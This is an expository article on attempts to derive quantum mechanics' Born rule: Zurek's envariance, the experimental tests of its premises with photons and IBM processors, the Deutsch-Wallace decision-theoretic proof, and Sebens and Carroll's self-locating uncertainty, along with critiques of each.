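One can write an equal-amplitude state equally well with s₁ and s₂ or with plus and minus as the possible outcomes for S. Schlosshauer and Fine objected that an observer of S therefore cannot tell from the state which events the probabilities belong to. Allahverdyan, Balian and Nieuwenhuizen concluded in *Understanding quantum measurement from the solution of dynamical models* (2011) that the derivation fails for this reason. They added that one can also write the state with non-orthogonal states of S, and that no symmetry can exclude these because a symmetry does not depend on how one writes the state.

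Repeatability excludes non-orthogonal states as outcomes but allows every orthogonal pair. The interaction between S and the instrument determines which pair the measurement distinguishes. The proof gives each member of any orthogonal pair a probability of 1/2, so its result does not depend on which pair is measured.

Allahverdyan and colleagues considered letting an instrument fix the pair, but rejected this for another reason. If S were in s₁ or s₂ with probability 1/2 each, and E likewise in one of its two states, the whole would be a mixture of definite states, and no such mixture is the entangled state. This objection would be decisive if Zurek's probabilities described a state S already occupies. But in the passage Schlosshauer and Fine quote, the probabilities describe an observer's guess, before the measurement, about what the observer's memory will contain afterward.

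### Tests with photons

Vermeyden, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *An Experimental Test of Envariance*, used pairs of photons with entangled polarizations, in the state

(|H⟩|V⟩ − |V⟩|H⟩)/√2,

where H is horizontal and V vertical. One photon served as S and the other as E. Whatever rotation one applies to the polarization of S, the same rotation of E restores this state. The team measured the pair untouched, then with S rotated, then with both rotated. They used steps of 30° about four axes in the abstract space of polarization states, and took 36 combinations of polarization measurements each time.

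They first compared the states by their fidelity, which is 1 for identical states and 0 for orthogonal ones. In one example, a 90° rotation of S reduced the fidelity with the original state to 0.501, and the same rotation of E brought it back to 0.995. The average fidelity for the restored states was 99.66 ± 0.04 percent. But fidelity compares density matrices, which physicists reconstruct from the photon counts using the Born rule, so it is circular to use it as evidence for premises of that rule.

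The team therefore also compared the counts directly, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient. This is the sum of √(pᵢqᵢ) over all results, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the relative frequencies of result i before and after. It equals 1 when the frequencies agree exactly, and the measured value was 99.963 ± 0.005 percent. However, the coefficient can be high even for very different states. For two orthogonal Bell states (maximally entangled states of two two-state systems), it is 7/9, or about 78 percent, because the 36 measurements form nine pairs of settings and the two states give the same frequencies in seven of them.

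Imperfect entanglement and drift in the photon source account for the small shortfall. The team also considered how large an error in the Born rule would be if it caused the whole shortfall. They fitted a model in which probabilities follow the nth power of the amplitude instead of the square, and found n = 2.01 ± 0.02. This result directly limits departures from the rule, whether or not Zurek's proof is sound.

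Their experiment tested only whether a second operation restores the joint state. Harris and colleagues tested three premises in two experiments. The first entangled one photon's polarization with another's orbital angular momentum, a property related to the twist of the light wave. In the second, both properties belonged to a single photon. With separate photons, the ban on faster-than-light signals could explain why a swap on one has no visible effect on the other. Within a single photon, a signal has no distance to cross, so the ban cannot explain the result.

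| Premise tested | Related assumption | Photon pairs | Single photons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap and counterswap restore the joint state | Locality, in part: the joint state fixes the predictions | 0.9976 ± 0.0058 | 0.9915 ± 0.0041 |
| A swap on E leaves the frequencies for S unchanged | Independence | 0.9998 ± 0.0082 | 0.9998 ± 0.0021 |
| Partners occur together | Pairing, and by extension outcomes | 99.3% and 98.5% | 98.1% and 98.4% |

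The first two rows give Bhattacharyya coefficients, and the third shows how often the expected partner appeared. A swap on S itself also left the frequencies for S nearly unchanged, with coefficients of 0.9984 for the pairs and 0.9995 for the single photons. This result is closer to a check of the proof's conclusion than of a premise, because swapping two outcomes leaves their frequencies unchanged only if they are equally frequent.

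These coefficients, too, can stay close to 1 even when a swap changes the odds noticeably. The tests of S alone used three settings with two results each. If a swap on E changed the odds in one setting from 70:30 to 30:70, as under the invented rule, and had no effect in the other two, the coefficient would be 0.972, which both experiments exclude. A change from 55:45 to 45:55 would give 0.9983, which is within the error of either measurement. Another weakness of the photon-pair experiment is that the team did not physically swap the orbital angular momentum, but measured it in a mirror-image basis, which is equivalent in theory. In the single-photon experiment, a pair of lenses performed the swap.

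### Tests on quantum processors

Deffner (2016), in *Demonstration of entanglement assisted invariance on IBM's Quantum Experience*, ran swaps and counterswaps on a public IBM processor with five qubits (the two-state units of a quantum computer). The Bhattacharyya coefficient between the observed and predicted frequencies averaged 95.5 percent for two qubits, 88.7 percent for three and 73.6 percent for five. With five qubits, nearly half the runs ended in neither of the two expected patterns, and Deffner did not consider that demonstration convincing.

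The processor could measure only whether each qubit was up or down, so an ordinary mixture, with both qubits up half the time and both down the other half, would have passed the two-qubit swap test just as well. Another of Deffner's runs was a better test for entanglement because it replaced the swaps with operations that turn up and down into superpositions. These operations should leave the entangled state intact, whereas the mixture would give all four combinations equally often and a coefficient of about 71 percent. Deffner obtained 95.8 percent.

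Ferrari and Amoretti (2018) extended the swap test to a larger machine in *Demonstration of Envariance and Parity Learning on the IBM 16 Qubit Processor*. The coefficient was about 90 percent for two qubits and 22 percent for sixteen. They attribute the decline to noise, which increases with the number of qubits, so the figures are better evidence about the processor than about envariance.

### What frequencies leave open

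Harris and colleagues tested the premises of the proof on only one particular state, with equal amplitudes. The step to unequal amplitudes also depends on fine-graining and on the rules for combining probabilities, which their experiments did not examine. They therefore go too far in regarding the experiments as a check of the Born rule in general.

The tests could have falsified Zurek's independence assumption by showing that a swap on E measurably changed the frequencies for S. But a textbook theory that postulates the Born rule predicts the same results, so the results are not evidence for deriving the rule rather than postulating it. Whether the premises follow from quantum theory without collapse is a question of logic, which the tests cannot settle.

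Measured frequencies also cannot explain why there is probability at all. An experimenter counts the results that have occurred and treats their proportions as estimates of probabilities. In a theory where every result occurs on some branch, that treatment needs a justification. Barnum, who had replaced one of Zurek's assumptions and defended the others, listed this as an open question.

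## Two other derivations: rational betting and self-location

An Everettian physicist who knows the joint state before a measurement can work out that every outcome will occur, so there seems to be nothing left to be uncertain about. In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2009) distinguishes the incoherence problem of how anything can be a probability if every outcome occurs from the quantitative problem of why the squared amplitude should be that probability. Envariance mainly addresses the quantitative problem. Zurek answers the incoherence problem only briefly, and two other derivations start from fuller answers.

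### Zurek's unpredictable record

In his 2005 paper, Zurek asks how likely an observer's next record is to be of s₁, given the records the observer already has. The observer knows the state of S perfectly but cannot tell which record will follow. Zurek considers this ignorance sufficient for probabilities, so he assigns them to future records rather than to states of S. This approach also covers measurements that destroy the system, as when a detector absorbs a photon, because the records remain distinct.

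Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, find this reasonable only if a single outcome will occur. An observer who expects all the records to exist has no further fact to be ignorant of. They add that Zurek meets the challenge by moving from many-worlds to a view of his own, which makes them doubt that his proof applies to Everettian theory.

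Zurek calls that view the existential interpretation. Observers find their memory in one of its pointer states and assign the rest of the universe a state consistent with that record. Once the environment holds copies of the record, observers can act "as if" there had been a definite but unknown outcome. Only someone who had perfect control of the environment and gave up knowing the outcome to measure the global state could expose an inconsistency. Zurek uses Everett's theory without collapse but, according to Ridley (2025) in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, does not completely subscribe to many worlds. This lets him speak of "the" future record, but it does not help a convinced Everettian, for whom there are several.

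### Deutsch's game

In *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, Deutsch (1999) asked how a rational player should bet if they accept quantum theory without the Born rule and have consistent preferences. In each game someone measures a system in a known state and pays the player an amount that depends on the result. The value of a game is the guaranteed payment that the player would consider exactly as good. Deutsch counted payoffs in units of utility, chosen so that two payoffs together are worth their sum.

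Suppose that "up" and "down" have equal amplitudes and that the game pays 10 for up and nothing for down. Call its value V.

1. Subtract 10 from both payoffs. The game now pays 0 for up and −10 for down, and it is worth V − 10.
2. Take the banker's side of the original game instead. It pays −10 for up and 0 for down. What one side wins the other loses, so it is worth −V.
3. These two new games offer the same payoffs at equal amplitudes, with up and down exchanged. If the exchange makes no difference, V − 10 = −V, so V = 5.

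This is the value at even odds, although no step mentions probability. Deutsch described the result as deriving a "tends to" from a "does".

He extended it to four equal outcomes by replacing each payoff with another two-way game, and then used the four-outcome rule to derive the rule for three. Let v be the value of a game with three equal outcomes, and add a fourth outcome that pays v. The enlarged game is still worth v, because the player gets either v or something worth v. By the four-outcome rule, it is also worth a quarter of the sum of its four payoffs. Solving for v gives a third of the sum of the original three payoffs.

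For unequal amplitudes, Deutsch adds a side bet whose value is zero. Suppose up has amplitude √(2/3) and pays 10, while down has amplitude √(1/3) and pays 0. A player who gets the up result also wins or loses 1 on a second measurement, whose two outcomes have equal amplitudes. The payoffs are now 11, 9 and 0, each with amplitude √(1/3), so the game is worth 20/3, the same as a two-thirds chance of 10. The side bet plays the same role as the extra system in Zurek's fine-graining.

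Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, replied that the derivation fails because it contains hidden probabilistic assumptions. Step 3 of the example above could contain one. A player who always assigns "up" a probability of 0.7 values the original game at 7, the reduced game at −3 and the banker's game at −7. Those values satisfy the rules used in steps 1 and 2 and violate only step 3, so it is a separate assumption that the exchange is harmless.

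Zhang finds another hidden assumption in step 1, that the weights of the outcomes sum to 1. For any player who values games by weights, subtracting 10 from every payoff lowers the value by exactly 10 only if this assumption holds. But Deutsch has an independent reason for the step, since losing 10 whatever happens is a certain loss of 10. The gap in step 3 is more serious.

According to Zurek, Wallace replied that Barnum and colleagues had read Deutsch's argument as if measurements caused collapse, and that their criticism does not apply to an Everettian reading. Wallace still had to say why the exchange is harmless. In his early versions he assumed that a bet's value depends only on the state, the quantity measured and the payoffs, not on how the measurement is carried out. As Sebens and Carroll point out, he proved this assumption equivalent to the claim that a rational agent is indifferent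 between bets that give each reward the same total squared amplitude. That claim is much more contentious, because anyone who doubted the Born rule would doubt it too.

### Wallace's theorem

By 2009 Wallace had a proof that did not start from either claim. It compares the physical states that two bets produce. If the agent gets a reward for up, the measurement and payment lead to

(|up⟩|reward⟩ + |down⟩|nothing⟩)/√2.

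If the agent gets it for down, they lead to

(|up⟩|nothing⟩ + |down⟩|reward⟩)/√2.

Now let someone on each branch erase the record of the spin and leave it in a blank state |0⟩. Both bets then end in

|0⟩(|reward⟩ + |nothing⟩)/√2.

The agent cares about the reward and not about the spin, so erasing the spin makes neither bet worse. After the erasure, the two bets produce the same state, so the agent can have no reason to prefer one. In a theory with collapse, this comparison would not be possible, because each bet would leave only one of its two terms.

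The full theorem has ten axioms. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, a critique first posted in 2008 and later extended to this proof, lists them by Wallace's own headings: four on which acts are available, two general principles of rationality and four specific to the Everettian case. Most of the weight rests on these:

- **Ordering.** The agent ranks the available acts consistently.
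- **Consistency over time.** If all the agent's future selves would prefer one later act to another, the agent should prefer it now.
- **Dependence on the state.** Preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that the acts produce.
- **Indifference to branching.** If a process splits a branch but leaves everyone's reward as it was, the agent does not mind whether it happens.

Indifference to branching also extends the argument to unequal amplitudes. An agent facing two branches of weights 2/3 and 1/3 can let a further measurement split the heavier one into two branches of weight 1/3. This leaves the rewards, and therefore the value of the bet, unchanged, and all three branches now have equal weight.

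According to the "red herring" critique, Wallace has proved only that his assumptions imply the Born rule, and the real question is whether to grant them. Mandolesi (*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, 2018) checked the formal proof in one paper and examined the concepts and axioms in the next, concluding that the theorem does not show it would be rational for Everettian agents to use the rule. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) offers a new derivation inspired by Deutsch's, partly out of doubt that his principles are as straightforward as he thought. Ridley objects to the whole strategy on the grounds that nature does not depend on what people consider rational.

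Wallace has two general replies. First, he argues that a future person is me because of that person's causal and structural relations to my present self. The successors who receive an Everettian agent's rewards all have those relations to the agent, and he sees no reason to care less about any one of them because there are several. Second, he argues that ordinary decision theory is no better off. It requires a gambler to bet according to some set of probabilities, but it allows the gambler to give an apparently fair coin a 99 percent chance of heads. Most philosophers postulate that people should match their degrees of belief to the objective chances they know, whereas Wallace claims to prove the corresponding link for squared amplitudes.

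This answers the complaint that only Everettians owe a justification. It gives less support to indifference to branching, because I can care about each of my successors and also care how many there are. As Wallace says, the theorem also doesn't explain how observed frequencies can be evidence for quantum theory. It gives a rule for betting when the amplitudes are known, which isn't yet a reason to believe the theory they come from.

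### Not knowing which branch one is on

Sebens and Carroll wanted an account of belief rather than betting. They locate probability in the short interval after the branching and before the observer looks. When Alice measures a spin, her instrument decoheres in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a brain needs tens of milliseconds to process a thought. In between, each branch has a copy of Alice, and the copies are in identical states. Each can know the universal state exactly without knowing which branch she is on. Lev Vaidman had earlier proposed this self-locating uncertainty as the source of probability in many-worlds theory.

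Sebens and Carroll use their Epistemic Separability Principle to determine what credence, or degree of belief, Alice should give to each branch. Under this principle, her credence that she is in a particular subsystem of the universe should not depend on what happens outside the subsystems she might be in, provided that no further copies of her appear there. In a quantum measurement, they say, her credence about a detector should depend only on the reduced density matrix of herself and the detector.

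To apply the principle, they give Alice two displays. One shows up or down, and the other shows a heart for up and a diamond for down:

(|up⟩|♥⟩ + |down⟩|♦⟩)/√2.

Rewiring the second display would give

(|up⟩|♦⟩ + |down⟩|♥⟩)/√2.

The rewiring doesn't change the joint state of Alice and the spin display or that of Alice and the card display, each pair considered on its own, so her credences in "down" and "heart" stay the same. Hearts accompany "up" before the rewiring and "down" after it, so her credence in "up" equals her credence in "heart", which equals her credence in "down", and each is 1/2. The argument closely follows Zurek's chain of equalities, with the card display in the role of E.

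For weights of 2/3 and 1/3, Sebens and Carroll use three displays and compare two ways of wiring them. Every branch below has amplitude √(1/3).

| Branch | Wiring A | Wiring B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up, ♦, ♣ | up, ♥, ♣ |
| 2 | up, ♥, ♠ | up, ♥, ♣ |
| 3 | down, ♥, ♣ | down, ♦, ♠ |

Each display on its own has the same reduced state under both wirings, so Alice's credences in "down", "diamond" and "spade" do not depend on the wiring. These credences are equal because all three outcomes occur on the same branch under wiring B. Under wiring A they occur on three different branches, which are the only branches, so each branch gets 1/3. "Down" therefore gets 1/3 and "up" gets the remaining 2/3. The same credences hold for a measurement with only the spin display, because the state of Alice and that display is the same.

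A derivation of the Born rule that uses reduced density matrices is open to the charge of circularity that Zurek had tried to avoid. Sebens and Carroll reply that the matrices are well defined without probability and determine how an isolated part of the world evolves. They also give a version without the matrices, in which they assume that operations on the environment do not change Alice's credences. This assumption is close to Zurek's facts 1 and 2, and the version based on it avoids the part of the charge that concerns the matrices.

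Wallace, like Sebens and Carroll, uses decoherence to identify branches. Zurek objects that decoherence presupposes the Born rule. Sebens and Carroll assume that physics can identify branches without the Born rule.

### Is Alice really uncertain?

Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty…?*, denies that Sebens and Carroll have established any uncertainty. Before Alice looks, one can write the state in two ways:

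|Alice⟩(|up⟩ + |down⟩) = |Alice⟩|up⟩ + |Alice⟩|down⟩.

Alice's symbol appears once on the left and twice on the right, but this is only a difference in notation. We could instead say that there is one Alice, who has not yet interacted with the spin and so has nothing to be uncertain about. Kent also asks when the splitting occurs. If a distant measurement splits Alice instantly, we have to specify a reference frame, because simultaneity is relative. If the splitting spreads at the speed of light, we have to explain what carries it.

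Sebens and Carroll grant that both descriptions are possible. They prefer to say that everything branches whenever anything does, because otherwise the way we divide the detector into parts would affect whether a small part of it has branched. They accept the implication that events in the Andromeda galaxy constantly split people on Earth, and suggest that the number of copies may depend on the frame of reference while the credences do not. But if the division into branches is partly a matter of convention, it is hard to see how adopting one convention gives Alice a fact to be ignorant of. Kent's objection stands until someone explains what branches and observers are.

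Another objection is that the general principle may not cover the quantum case. It excludes cases in which new copies of an observer appear elsewhere, and splitting one branch into two creates another copy of Alice. Sebens and Carroll allow the quantum case because the extra copy lies within the same reduced density matrix, but they admit that the change could matter and call their derivation provisional. In *Epistemic Separability and Everettian Branches*, Richard Dawid and Simon Friederich argue that the quantum principle is not a special case of the general one, and that the only reason to accept it is the success of quantum mechanics, including the Born rule. If they are right, the quantum principle cannot be used to derive the rule.

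Kelvin McQueen and Vaidman have defended self-locating probability without the disputed principle. As Ridley describes their argument, it assumes that what an observer experiences in a region depends only on the physical description of that region, and that physically identical locations should be treated alike. Ridley objects that outcomes with equal amplitudes seldom occupy interchangeable locations, so the argument does not cover every measurement.

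Another objection, from the philosopher David Albert, is that the uncertainty comes too late, because people use quantum probabilities to decide what to do before they measure. Sebens and Carroll answer with a bet that costs $20 and pays $50 if an equal-amplitude measurement gives down. After the branching, every copy of Alice who has not yet looked will expect to gain $5 from the bet, so Alice should accept it beforehand. They concede that this argument needs a principle linking present choices to future preferences, and that it works only if each successor cares about her own branch alone. So for decisions they still need something like Wallace's axioms. Evidence is easier for them to account for, because Alice can learn from a result as long as she has credences before she sees it.

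### Why not count the branches?

Suppose a measurement has two outcomes, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and produces exactly one branch for each. The Born rule gives the first outcome, s₁, a probability of 2/3, while counting branches gives it 1/2. Sebens and Carroll point out that if branch counting were right, experiments would long ago have refuted Everettian theory.

The case for counting comes from a story by the philosopher Adam Elga. Dr. Evil, in his base on the moon, learns that someone on Earth has made a perfect duplicate of him and his surroundings. He cannot tell whether he is the original, and it seems he should give each possibility a credence of 1/2. By the same reasoning, Alice should seemingly give equal credence to being each of her copies.

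Zurek objects to branch counting because terms of unequal amplitude cannot be swapped and restored, so no symmetry makes them equally probable. Wallace objects that decoherence does not produce a definite number of branches, so in practice there is nothing to count, and that counting would make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. Sebens and Carroll illustrate this inconsistency with an equal-amplitude measurement, followed by a second measurement on the up branch only. If Alice counts branches, she begins with even odds, so she accepts a bet that wins $15 on down and loses $15 on up. After the second measurement there are two up branches and one down branch, so she also accepts a bet that wins $10 on up and loses $20 on down. Together, the two bets lose her $5 on every branch.

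Sebens and Carroll do not think this refutes her. Dr. Evil and his duplicate would also both lose money on a suitable pair of bets, one before the duplication and one after, yet equal credence still looks right in that case. Nor do they accept that a rule must be wrong because it is often impossible to apply. They object instead that the second measurement happened elsewhere and changed nothing about Alice or the detector she is wondering about, so it should not change her credence. A strengthened form of their principle, in which where or when a subsystem exists also makes no difference, gives Dr. Evil a credence of 1/2. They can thus keep equal credence for ordinary duplicates and the Born rule for branches.

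All three approaches exclude Zhang's "equal rule", which gives each of N possible results a probability of 1/N. Under this rule, the probabilities in any one measurement add up properly, but an event's probability can rise from 1/2 to 2/3 when someone divides it into two finer results. Ruling this out requires assuming that finer distinctions elsewhere make no difference. Zurek assumes this for actions on E, Wallace for branching that leaves rewards unchanged, and Sebens and Carroll for changes outside the observer and detector.

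Besides sharing this assumption, the derivations all apply a principle of indifference to the symmetries of a composite state under operations on one of its parts, as Ridley notes, following Aurélien Drezet. The two parts may be a system and its environment, or an outcome and a reward. Like Schlosshauer and Fine, Ridley objects that Zurek brings probabilities in from outside the theory, and adds that it is unclear what they are. The rival accounts do specify what the probabilities are, but only by making further assumptions.

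| | Envariance | Rational betting | Self-location |
|---|---|---|---|
| What probability is | The chance of a future record | The weight a branch has in rational decisions | Credence about which branch one is on |
| Symmetry premise | Acting on E alone does not change the odds for S | Bets that produce the same state have the same value | Changes elsewhere do not affect credence |
| Step to unequal amplitudes | An extra system interacts with E to give equal terms | Further branching that leaves rewards unchanged | Extra displays divide the heavier branch |
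| Main disputed assumption | That there is one future record to be ignorant of | That a rational agent is indifferent to branching | That the observer has split before looking |
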